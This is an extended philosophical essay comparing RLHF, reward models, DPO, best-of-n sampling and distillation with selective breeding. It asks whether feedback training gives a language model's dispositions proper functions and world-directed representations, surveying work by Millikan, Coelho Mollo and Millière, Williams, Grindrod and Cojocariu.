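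In a breeding programme, the breeder's picking of parents and the animals' living conditions usually both influence which traits change. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes the traits that domestic animals share to changes in how selection acts on reproduction, such as males on a farm no longer having to fight for mates. To separate the two influences, an experimenter can keep a control line with the same housing and food but choose its parents at random. If a trait changes in both lines, the change is probably due to the conditions, or to chance if there is only one line of each kind. If it changes only in the selected lines, and in several of them, the change is probably due to the picking.

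Inbred mice acquire some of their traits without any selection for them. To create an inbred strain, a laboratory mates brothers with sisters for at least 20 generations, until the mice are almost genetically identical. If one of the four copies of a gene in the founding pair is unusual but doesn't affect survival or breeding, it has a one in four chance of ending up in every mouse. In one substrain of the most widely used strain, "black 6", the mice lack a working copy of the gene *Nnt* and control their blood sugar poorly. The fault arose by mutation in that colony and spread unnoticed, while a sister substrain kept the normal gene. On the selected-effects theory, the fault has no function. It could gain one if laboratories began to breed these mice in preference to others because their poor control of blood sugar made them useful for studying diabetes.

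An experimenter could test whether a variant spread by chance by founding many new strains from the same ancestors. A neutral variant would become universal in a proportion of strains roughly equal to its starting frequency, while a favoured one would do so more often. Someone who has only one old breed and its pedigree can't tell the two apart, because either kind of variant can become universal in a single strain.

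Luck and selection can also combine, and definitions of function then differ on which effects count. Christie, Brusse and colleagues point out in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* that in small populations a trait may spread to every member even though it was much more likely to die out. If one of the trait's effects made its spread slightly more likely, Griffiths's definition counts that effect as a function, while Neander's and Millikan's wording seems to require more. The small leg muscles of Garland's mice may be an example. Even if they help mice run, selection for running was equally strong in all four lines, so it doesn't explain why every mouse in one line has them and none in two others do.

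## How choosing among model outputs compares with choosing breeding stock

In the experiments with foxes, hens and mice, the animals varied, the experimenters used a rule to choose parents, and the offspring inherited some of what made their parents different. RLHF has clear counterparts to the first two, because a model's answers vary and people choose among them. A counterpart to inheritance is harder to find, because neither an answer nor the model that produced it has offspring.

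### From sampled answers to new weights

A language model writes by repeatedly giving every possible next word a probability and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", so developers first train it on example questions and answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the stages that follow, which OpenAI made standard with InstructGPT in 2022.

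First, the model produces several answers to the same prompt. Suppose the prompt is a conversation in which a user wrongly objects to a correct answer. The model might repeat the answer, explain it, or apologise and then explain it. These replies correspond to the different hens in a flock. But hens differ partly because they carry different genes, whereas all three replies come from the same weights and differ because of random sampling.

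A rater compares two replies and marks the better one, much as a breeder picks the better of two hens. Both can choose only from the options they have. Lambert points out that the preferred reply may still be wrong, because the other may be worse. Similarly, a breeder with a poor flock has to breed from its best birds.

Developers then use these comparisons to train the reward model. This is usually a language model that they have altered so that it outputs a single number, the reward, for any answer to a prompt. The most common kind relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

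P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Developers adjust the reward model until its rewards make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. Ordinary breeding has no such stage. The nearest equivalent would be an apprentice who watches a breeder choose between pairs of hens and then takes over the choosing.

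In the last stage, the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The changed weights carry the effect of one round of choosing into the next, as inheritance does in breeding. But a rejected hen affects the next generation only by leaving no chicks, whereas a low-scoring answer changes the weights so that similar answers become less likely.

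The algorithm doesn't simply pursue the highest reward. It looks for weights that maximise

average reward − β × KL

where KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Developers choose β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. They need the penalty because the reward model is only a rough guide to what raters like, and a model that pursued its scores too far could end up with answers that score well and read badly. Breeders have no standard counterpart to the penalty, though a breeder who kept crossing the flock back to the original stock would also hold it near its starting point.

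### The selection equation

For a single prompt, there is an exact formula for the probabilities that would maximise average reward minus the penalty:

new probability ∝ old probability × e<sup>reward/β</sup>

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we divide each product by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) sets out this result for language models. The table shows the calculation for the three replies, with β equal to 1.

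| Reply to the objection | Old probability | Reward | e<sup>reward</sup> | Old probability × e<sup>reward</sup> | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the answer | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Explains the answer | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Apologises and explains | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

Biologists use an equation of the same form for strains that breed true. A strain's new share of the population is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. Fitness in a strain therefore corresponds to e<sup>reward/β</sup> in an answer. Suppose three strains of hen make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a flock, and the keeper lets them leave an average of 1, 2.72 and 7.39 chicks each. They will make up 18, 29 and 53 per cent of the next generation.

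If every hen left twice as many chicks, this would not affect the strains' shares in the next generation, because only relative fitness matters. Similarly, adding one point to every reward does not change the new probabilities. A higher β makes selection weaker. Raising it to 2 gives new probabilities of about 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35, which are closer to the starting ones.

Developers can repeat the procedure, each time measuring drift from the latest version of the model instead of the first. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in the ideal case, *k* such rounds should have the same result as one round with β divided by *k*. A second round in the example would bring the probabilities to about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, as would a second generation of the same selection in the flock. In the paper's experiments, though,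 repeated rounds gave better answers by the true standard than one round with a smaller β, so the outcome also depends on the path that training takes.

The formula also shows how much the average of any feature of the answers will change. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the change is the feature's covariance with e<sup>reward/β</sup>, divided by the average of e<sup>reward/β</sup>. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. This matches the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a population's average. If the three replies are 50, 100 and 150 words long, the average length rises from 85 words to about 118. As with the selection differential in the breeder's equation, this figure doesn't show why the longer replies did better. The selection *of* long replies may have been selection *for* apologies, which take up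 more words.

### How closely training follows the equation

The formula gives the ideal result of training, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the algorithms developers actually use only approximate it. Most of them are policy-gradient methods, which estimate how small changes in the weights would affect the average reward, make the changes that would raise it, and repeat. Researchers have compared these steps with the replicator equation, which describes continuous selection:

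rate of change of a share = share × (fitness − average fitness)

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) relates policy-gradient learning with the natural gradient to a version of the replicator equation for separate generations. That version multiplies each type's share of the population by e<sup>payoff</sup>, just as the formula for RLHF multiplies each output's probability by e<sup>reward/β</sup>. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Bloembergen and colleagues with the underlying equivalence, in which one learner's probabilities correspond to the shares in a population. The comparison can also include mutation and the penalty for drift. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) divides the course of a simple learning problem into contributions from selection and mutation, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) treats the penalty as a pull back towards the starting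 shares.

Ordinary policy-gradient methods follow the replicator equation less closely. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) adopts the equation as an idealisation because it is easier to solve, and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes ordinary gradient learning as a "warped" version of it. The average reward in the example starts at 0.7. Under the replicator equation, apologising gains probability at a rate of 0.2 × (2 − 0.7) = 0.26 and explaining at 0.3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.09, so apologising gains almost three times as fast. Under ordinary policy-gradient methods it gains only about 1.3 times as fast, because they give a larger push to answers that are already common.

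If two replies earn the same top reward, the replicator equation keeps the ratio between them constant, whereas the ordinary method raises the ratio of the more common reply to the other. If one of two equally fit strains spread faster than the other, a breeder would suspect chance, but in a model the updating rule alone can cause this difference. A selected-effects theorist therefore shouldn't assume that raters preferred a model's most common phrase to the alternatives.

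The formula isn't special to evolution either. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) explains that physicists call the same exponential form the Boltzmann distribution, and that control theorists used it before language-model researchers rediscovered it. The Boltzmann distribution describes how particles spread over energy levels, and no one infers from this that low energy has a function.

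Reasoning about evidence has the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets RLHF as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, argues that natural selection is Bayesian updating too. But when a doctor revises the odds of three diagnoses after a blood test, the diagnosis that fits best becomes more probable relative to the others without acquiring a function. To decide whether trained dispositions have functions, we have to look at what causes the probabilities to change.

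### One model and many answers

A flock contains many hens, and the ones the keeper prefers leave more chicks. RLHF normally involves only one model. Raters choose among its answers, and the algorithm then changes the model's weights. Breeding would be like this if a keeper compared one hen's eggs and then altered the hen.

This difference matters less to Millikan's account than one might expect, because her conditions concern copying in general. Roughly, she counts one thing as a reproduction of another if it has certain features because the other had them, so that changing the original would have changed the copy. A photocopy is a reproduction in this sense. A policy-gradient method raises the probability of the specific words in a high-scoring answer. If the model had earned its high score by apologising in French, it would have become more likely to apologise in French. Earlier apologies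 therefore cause later ones to resemble them, and the model produces the later ones partly because the earlier ones earned a high reward.

A later apology is rarely a copy of just one earlier answer, since each change to the weights combines the effects of many answers. But Millikan writes of copying "some prior item or items", which allows for several originals. She also holds that a dog's trained sitting has a function, whether or not the dog ever has puppies. Someone who accepts this has little reason to deny that a model's apologies have functions just because the model has no offspring.

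Training preserves and strengthens the disposition to apologise within one set of weights instead of copying it. In this respect the disposition is more like synapses than bred traits, and on Garson's account synapses have functions even though they don't reproduce.

Griffiths's definition needs more alteration. We can measure what proportion of replies are of a given kind (apologies make up 53 per cent after training), but replies have no offspring by which to measure fitness. We would have to replace fitness with e<sup>reward/β</sup>, which determines how much more common a kind of reply becomes. The definition then works much as it does for hens. Apologising has the function of producing whichever effect earned the reward, provided that recent training still explains how common apologies are.

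Garson's stricter account of populations adds the requirement that members affect one another's prospects. A model's answers meet this requirement when a rater compares two of them, because the rater can't prefer both. They also meet it in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), where the model writes a group of answers to one prompt and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group. The same answer can become more likely after appearing in a weak group and less likely after appearing in a strong one, much as a hen's chance of a place in the breeding pen depends on the other hens. It wouldn't be enough that the probabilities of the answers add up to 1, because the proportions of hard and soft rocks on Garson's hillside also add up to 1, and the rocks don't compete.

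### How much selection is enough

The philosopher John Matthewson argues that natural selection comes in degrees. Nose hairs help a little by keeping out dust. The channels that carry chloride ions out of cells help far more, and people whose channels don't work have cystic fibrosis. If a proper function depends on selection, we must either find how strong selection must be to confer one, or accept that functions come in degrees too. Matthewson doubts that biology provides a principled cut-off. Someone could reply that any selection at all is enough, and that we ignore the trivial functions this produces.

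RLHF makes the problem easy to see because developers set the strength of selection. In the example, apologising gains 33 percentage points when β is 1 and 15 points when β is 2. With a very large β it would gain almost nothing. It would be odd if apologising had a function at one value of β and none at a slightly higher one, so either of the other two answers seems better than a cut-off. But the answer that any selection is enough implies that a habit of putting a comma in the right place would have a function even if it raised the reward by only a thousandth of a point.

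Matthewson's point doesn't resolve the worry that RLHF is not selection at all, since even weak selection among hens is selection. But it does show that if we grant nose hairs a function, we can't deny one to a trained disposition just because the effect on the probabilities is small.

### Directed change

Breeders mostly have to wait for useful variants to appear. In training, the algorithm calculates which direction of change in each weight would raise the reward, then changes all the weights together. A breeder with the same ability would know which small change to each of a hen's genes would lead to more eggs, and could make all the changes at once.

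The answers still arise by something like trial and error. The model draws them at random, and the algorithm learns only from those drawn. If the model never apologises during training, no apology can earn a reward, however much raters would have liked one. After the answers are rewarded, the algorithm calculates how to change the weights so that successful answers become more common. An apology that has earned a high reward has therefore actually succeeded, unlike Henshall's corkscrew, which was only expected to work. So Garson's objection to Goblot counts no more against RLHF than against breeding.

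Millikan's and Griffiths's definitions concern why a feature was kept or copied, so neither requires variants to arise blindly, and Eaton accepts that breeders often plan variation. The directed change to a model's weights matters indirectly, because each weight affects answers to many prompts. Rewarding apologies to one sort of user may therefore alter how the model responds to different requests. These other changes are by-products, like pale legs in a flock that a keeper breeds for eggs. A breeder sees the whole bird before breeding from her and can reject a good layer that limps, whereas the algorithm changes the whole model on the evidence of a few answers.

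### The reward model as deputy

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on human raters' comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model answered 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers. The raters never saw the answers that changed the weights in that stage. They resemble a breeder who trains an apprentice and then leaves the apprentice to judge the animals.

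Selection then depends on how the apprentice chooses. An apprentice who wrongly concluded that the breeder wanted pale legs would be selecting for pale legs, whatever the breeder liked. Similarly, RLHF selects for whichever features of an answer cause the reward model to score it highly. Raters may have cared about some of these features, but others may have gained high scores only because the raters made too few comparisons to rule them out.

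A disposition that spreads only because the reward model scores it highly can have the function of earning a high reward. It can't have the function of winning raters' approval, because raters never approved of it. The reward model therefore does more than pass on the raters' choices.

Raters can also check the effects of training with the reward model. Lambert advises collecting comparisons of answers from the latest version of the language model, and reports that the developers of Llama 2 collected human preferences in 14 stages. Raters who do this are judging the results of earlier training, as a breeder judges each new generation. They can mark down answers that they dislike but the reward model scored highly, though flattery may persist because raters like it too.

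Some developers train models on raters' choices without using a reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights directly on recorded pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Those answers may come from another model, so a model can acquire a habit of apologising from another model's apologies. The habit can still meet Millikan's copying condition, because the original and the copy needn't have the same producer, as when people pick up words from one another.

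### Picking single answers and whole models

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the best. If the model in the example writes four replies each time, the user will see an apology 59 per cent of the time, an explanation 35 per cent and a bare repetition 6 per cent. Apologies are then slightly more common than after RLHF, which raised them to 53 per cent in the table. But best-of-n sampling leaves the weights unchanged, so the model writes its next four replies with the same probabilities as before. Similarly, a dog show doesn't change the next generation of dogs if the winners never breed. On the selected-effects theory, best-of-n sampling gives the model's dispositions no functions, however often developers use it.

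Rejection sampling adds the missing inheritance, because developers again keep the best answers but then train the model to imitate them. Lambert reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to build a set of about 800,000 examples for its R1 model. Rejection sampling is closer to breeding than the usual form of RLHF is, because the selected answers serve as patterns for later ones and the rejected answers have no further influence, like hens that leave no chicks.

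Developers also choose among whole models. They save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at various points in training, and they may run the training several times with different settings. They then test the results and keep the best. These competitors have different weights, and developers copy all of the winner's weights to the computers that run the finished model and into any further stage of training. Griffiths's definition fits this case with little alteration if we count a checkpoint's copies as its offspring. Developers also judge more of a model's abilities this way than when they choose among outputs, since a version that explains itself well but has become worse at arithmetic may fail the tests.

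However, choosing among a few checkpoints shapes a model much less than the training that produced them. It can also spread dispositions by chance. Suppose the chosen checkpoint happens to apologise more than the others, and no test measured apologies. The habit will then appear in every copy of the model, much as the *Nnt* fault spread through a colony of black 6 mice, but the choice will not have given it a function.

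Some recent models also inherit dispositions from several others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming. The company then trained a single model to match the specialists' probabilities, and this step replaced the usual last round of mixed reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 combines nine such specialists, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra combines more than ten.

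In this method, known as distillation, the specialists are trained with rewards and the final model is trained to copy what they do. The final model therefore has some of its dispositions because they led to rewards in other models. In this respect, it is more like a hen, whose traits were selected in her ancestors, than a dog that learns to sit through its own rewards.

### Who does the choosing now

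Human raters no longer supply all the rewards. When a program can check the answer to a task, such as a sum or code with tests, developers often use the result as the reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* shows that the ideal result of training follows the same formula as in RLHF, with only the source of the reward changed. When a program can't check the answer, another model may judge it, often using a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer.

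Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. In 2026, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent.

Even so, Lambert thinks AI feedback will never fully replace human data, and reports that many in the industry regard their human data as a major advantage. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but fairly unbiased, while AI judgements are consistent but biased. For example, models tend to prefer their own answers. Nvidia has used a mixture of human and AI judgements for some of its models.

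*DeepSeek-V4* describes a procedure that relies much less on raters. DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model. Programs check the tasks that are easy to verify. For the others, the model being trained judges the answers itself, following rubrics, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and to answer at the same time. The report describes the remaining human contribution as "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", without giving a number. In the model's documentation, DeepSeek (2026) says only that it builds or annotates question-and-answer pairs "manually or automatically".

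Anthropic also uses its models as judges. It reports that Claude helps to produce training data for future versions of itself, including rankings of possible responses. The standard comes from *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour and was written mainly by people, with contributions from several Claude models. Human raters evidently still take part in training at some laboratories, but we can't say from the public documents that they make most of the choices, and at DeepSeek they apparently don't.

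It is then less clear who corresponds to the breeder. When answers are checked automatically, the person who wrote the test has set the conditions for success without picking any particular answer, much as Lenski's team did for their bacteria. When answers are graded with rubrics, the breeder may be whoever wrote the criteria. But *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that learns from people's preferences between research reports to write a rubric for each question. Those rubrics then help to train other models, so a person's preference for one report over another can affect a model they have never heard of.

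Those who trace functions to the breeder's purpose have to decide whose purposes count, because the raters, the rubric writers and the company may all want different things. The selected-effects theory requires no breeder, so it is enough to find out which effects were rewarded.

Peafowl may be a better comparison than hens for a model that judges its own answers. A peahen's chicks can inherit both her preference for certain trains and their father's train, and the biologist R. A. Fisher argued that the preference and the trait could therefore drive each other to extremes. In DeepSeek's procedure, the same weights produce the answers and the judgements, so training changes both. The rubrics and the few human annotations limit how far the answers and judgements can drift from what people want. Where those limits fail, the selected-effects theory implies that a disposition has the function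 of satisfying the model's own judgement, even if no person would have chosen the answers it produces.

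## Whether human feedback gives a model functions of its own or borrows them from the raters

If a rater marks down an answer for naming the wrong capital of Poland, a fact about Poland helps shape the model's later answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that this kind of training can give a model functions that concern the world and not just text. Their critics mostly accept that training is a kind of selection, but object that it selects only for good predictions of text or agreement with human beliefs, or that the model borrows its connection to the world from the raters.

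### How rewarding true answers could give a model a function

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the lists of numbers a language model computes with refer to things in the world or mean something only to the people who read its output. A model trained only on text might be like someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. That person can look up one string of characters after another without learning what any of them stands for.

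Their answer draws on a version of teleosemantics in which an inner state represents something if it carries information about that thing, has the function of carrying that information, and guides the system because it carries it. Some cells in the visual cortex, for example, have the function of detecting edges because natural selection favoured them for doing so. They misrepresent when they fire at an edge that isn't there, as happens in some optical illusions.

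A model can get information about the world from the people who wrote its training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it because others have told them about it. It is harder to show that a model's states have the *function* of carrying such information. During pre-training, which comes before RLHF, the model learns to predict the next word of existing text, and its success depends only on that text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call prediction the model's "proximate" function. They look for "ultimate" functions that the model performs by predicting words, such as describing the world accurately.

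Their main example is an idealised case of DPO, which trains a model directly on recorded preferences. The argument has five steps:

1. Judges compare pairs of answers and prefer whichever is more accurate, ignoring everything else.
2. Training makes accurate answers more probable by strengthening the internal states that help to produce them.
3. Some of these states help because they carry information about the facts.
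4. These states therefore acquire the function of carrying that information, and the model acquires the function of giving accurate answers.
5. A false answer is then a failure by the model's own standard, however fluent it is.

The first step assumes that judges can always tell which answer is more accurate, but real raters can't. The third step makes a claim about what happens inside the model that only experiments can confirm. If both hold, the conclusion follows on the selected-effects theory. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia would be failing to perform its function, as a diseased heart does when it can't pump.

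Coelho Mollo and Millière substantially revised the paper in 2025. The 2023 version relied mainly on RLHF and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In that version, they only speculated that pre-training might be enough in special cases such as games. The revision extends the RLHF argument to other training on preferences and adds a separate argument about pre-training. In some limited domains, the most efficient way to predict a text may be to keep track of what it describes, and pre-training would then favour states that do so. In-context learning is now part of this second argument.

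The revised paper also discusses two models with identical weights. One had the usual training, including training on preferences, while the other had only pre-training and reached the same weights by coincidence. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some states have functions in the first model but not in the second. Millikan accepts the same verdict for a person's accidental double. The verdict implies that nobody could discover a model's functions just by inspecting its weights.

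Functions that depend on the thoughts of raters or keepers can't explain how thoughts first came to be about things. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't need them to, because they distinguish basic representations, such as those of the edge detectors, from representations that get some of their content from others, and they place the model's states in the second group. The model continues a chain of testimony that began with people who could already think about the world.

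### Functions from reducing error

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on raters. Every kind of training they consider reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model is doing. In pre-training, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that the function of an arrangement of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. They call training "a form of artificial selection", though they compare it with evolution in the wild rather than with breeding. They don't think it matters that training, unlike mutation, makes changes in a set direction, because training and evolution both provide a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

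This account covers more of a model's training than the argument about true answers does, but it doesn't settle what the functions are. If an arrangement of weights survived because it improved predictions, its function may be only to predict words. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can predict words by representing the world. For instance, some grasp of physics makes it easier to predict the next word of a physics textbook.

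Their best-developed example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a description of the board. The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered the activity that the probe relied on, the model predicted moves as if the pieces on the board had changed. The model was therefore using this activity to predict moves. If the activity also improved the model's predictions during training, then tracking the board is one of the activity's functions.

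But an Othello board is a very small world. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the rules of Othello are much like a grammar, in that they allow some moves and forbid others. The experiment shows that training on sequences can produce states that track something the sequences never describe, but it doesn't show that a model tracks cities or uranium in the same way.

### If Poland moved its capital

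Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, starts instead from the fact that models' internal states often mirror patterns in the world. For example, the states a model enters when it processes colour words resemble one another roughly as the colours do. Williams warns that such correspondences are easy to find and may be accidental. They matter only if the model uses them and its success depends on them, so we first need to know what counts as success.

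To settle this, Williams follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in looking at which outcomes stabilised a disposition in the past. Frogs snap at small black flying things, and this disposition lasted because those things were usually food, so a frog that catches something inedible has failed.

Williams then imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it at first. A model that nobody has retrained still answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw". For Williams, which description is right depends on the model's training. Pre-training rewards whatever people are likely to write, even when it is false. In RLHF, raters reject some answers because they are false or incoherent, so the "semantic appropriateness" of the answers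 helps cause the model's later dispositions. After RLHF, "Warsaw" can therefore count as a failure.

This doesn't establish that any model represents Poland. Williams calls that a live possibility that experiments could test. Researchers could push a model's internal states closer either to the true relations between countries and capitals or to the statistics of which names occur together, and see which change improved its answers more. The test needs cases where the relations and the statistics differ, such as Australia, whose name may well occur more often with Sydney than with Canberra.

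Williams describes an experiment in which researchers shifted two models' internal states away from the true coordinates of cities, and the models became worse at naming a city's country. But the researchers didn't try the same with word statistics. Neither model had gone through RLHF, so on Williams's account their success should have been measured by how probable their answers were, not how accurate.

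The Polish example also shows a gap in the argument from RLHF. Raters who hadn't heard about the move would go on rewarding "Warsaw". Their approval would depend on their beliefs about Poland, which usually match the facts but wouldn't here.

### Doubts that the functions concern the world

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts that either stage of training gives a model's inner states functions that concern the world. To challenge the case for pre-training, he imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. A model trained on it would probably still learn to predict the next word and write convincing new text. This shows that predicting words doesn't require tracking the world. But the 2025 argument about pre-training requires only that a model sometimes tracks the world when it learns from text that describes it,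 and Grindrod's example doesn't rule that out.

Grindrod objects that RLHF is a "relatively marginal procedure". Models were already impressive before training on human feedback, and he finds it odd that such a small addition should determine whether their states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's impressiveness is a separate matter from whether its states have meaning. Simple animals have meaningful states, and a complex system could produce impressive output without having any.

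Breeding supports this reply. Keepers who bred out the hen's urge to sit on eggs made only a small change to a bird that already worked, but if breeding confers functions, that change has one. The size of a change and the time it took affect how much of the animal is the breeder's work, but they don't determine what the change is for.

Grindrod nevertheless thinks that a model's outputs are meaningful, because the words already have meanings. He applies Millikan's theory of language, on which people keep reproducing a word because of what it does for speakers and hearers. A model that has learned from a vast record of such uses continues the word's lineage. Grindrod also draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who divided the people who use a name into two groups. Some have dealt with the named thing itself and so can add to what their community knows about it, while others only use the name.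 Everyone alive today is in the second group with respect to Aristotle, and models are in it with respect to everything, so Grindrod calls them "parasitic on human language users".

The word "Warsaw" in a model's answer can therefore have its usual function even if nothing inside the model represents the city. The word gets this function from other people, just as it does when a child first says it. But because the function belongs to the word and not to the model's disposition to give true answers, it isn't evidence for or against the claim that training gives that disposition a function.

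*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that after pre-training a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning, the further training that includes RLHF, redirects them towards human beliefs. Those beliefs reach the model through text and through people's judgements of its outputs. The paper also argues that a system can understand things, and be competent in ways that matter in the world, without states that represent the world itself.

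Others also think a model relates to the world through people. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) holds that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply the data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that a model represents a class of appropriate language constructed by its makers. On this view, the makers' idea of appropriate language works much like a breed standard, which describes an ideal dog rather than an actual one.

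A keeper decides whether to breed from a hen based on what he believes about her eggs. Her trait is still for laying, because his belief depends on the eggs themselves. Raters likewise always reward an answer based on what they believe about the facts. If they believe that Warsaw is the capital of Poland because it is, the truth of the answer helps explain its success.

When raters share a misconception, they prefer a false answer that fits it to a true one. If this happens regularly on some subject, training on that subject favours agreement with the raters, and the paper's conclusion is correct there. That doesn't show the conclusion is correct for subjects on which raters are well informed.

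### The borrowing charge

The most direct objection to the revised paper is Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (2023), which appeared in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023. Cojocariu accepts that training is genuine selection and that text carries traces of the world into a model's weights. He asks what a system must deal with successfully to be selected. A frog has to catch flies and goes hungry if its detector misfires too often, whereas a model has to produce language that people approve of. Raters judge whether an answer is true by comparing the text with their own beliefs, and the model receives only a score. Cojocariu writes that "the grounding lives in the rater," so the model's history of selection borrows its connection to the world from the raters.

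Cojocariu identifies three things that go together in the frog and come apart in the model:

- **The medium of selection.** The frog deals with flies and ponds, and the model deals with text.
- **The source of the standard.** The frog's own bodily needs determine what counts as success. For the model, the raters' knowledge of the world does.
- **The kind of usefulness.** Catching flies keeps the frog alive, whereas the model only has to produce suitable language.

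He thinks nobody noticed that teleosemantics depended on these three going together because in organisms they always do. In his view, language models are the first systems in which they separate.

Goldstein and Levinstein mention artificial selection in passing, but bred animals play no part in the arguments that feedback confers functions or in Cojocariu's objection. The comparisons with dogs that follow therefore don't come from these sources.

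A border collie gathers sheep by circling them, staring and creeping forward, a modified form of hunting that stops short of the kill. Over many generations, shepherds kept and bred from the dogs that moved sheep well. The shepherds set the standard, and the behaviour was useful because they wanted their sheep moved. The dogs had no use of their own for a flock in a pen. Selection still depended on how the dogs moved real sheep.

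On the selected-effects view, herding is still a function of the dog's behaviour, not just something shepherds want. Today's collies herd because earlier ones moved sheep and left more descendants by doing so. The shepherd's interest explains why moving sheep led to more puppies, much as a cold climate explains why thick fur helps foxes leave more offspring. The fur's function isn't borrowed from the climate, so the shepherd's role doesn't make the function of herding a borrowed one. People who think a trait's purpose comes from its maker's intention would disagree about the collie, but Cojocariu's charge isn't based on that theory.

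If depending on people's interests made a function borrowed, the collie's herding function would be borrowed too. The claim that a model's functions are borrowed therefore can't be based on the source of the standard or the kind of usefulness. It has to be based on the fact that models deal with text, or on some other difference between a model and a dog.

Cojocariu describes two further differences. The first is that a frog's detector responds to the fly in front of it and stops firing when the fly is gone, while a model's states depend on text. He imagines settlers on Mars who bring a model trained on Earth. Their use of words like "heavy" and "outside" soon changes, because going outside without protection would kill them. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

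A selected-effects theorist can agree that this is terrible advice but add that it is a *failure* only if the model's function was to give good advice. The example is hard to interpret because every rater lived on Earth, so training never distinguished advice that is good on Earth from advice that is good wherever the user is. Similarly, if shepherds tested the dogs they bred only on sheep, that history doesn't determine whether the function of herding is to move sheep or to move livestock in general.

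The other difference is experience. Cojocariu believes that organisms achieve grounding before they have any language, by encountering things that matter to them, as a cat encounters a mouse. Collies have such encounters with sheep, so comparing models with collies can't answer this part of his argument. If he is right, a model's dispositions could have proper functions even if its states referred to nothing. His view would then be an objection to teleosemantics as a theory of reference for models, not to the claim that feedback confers functions.

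### Sheep, birds and raters

The reply from sheepdogs is weakest where it depends on the sheep. Working shepherds judged a collie by whether its circling moved the flock, so the sheep's movement was a causal link between the dog's behaviour and the decision to breed from it. But a model's answer about Warsaw has no effect on Warsaw. During training it may have affected only a rater, which suggests that the disposition behind it is for affecting raters and nothing else.

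Some signals have functions that concern the world even though they act only on an audience. The book chapter *Teleosemantics* discusses monkeys that give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The leopard call makes other monkeys run into trees, which is the right thing to do if there is a leopard nearby. According to the chapter, the hearers' response determines what the call represents, because the call is true when that response would help them survive.

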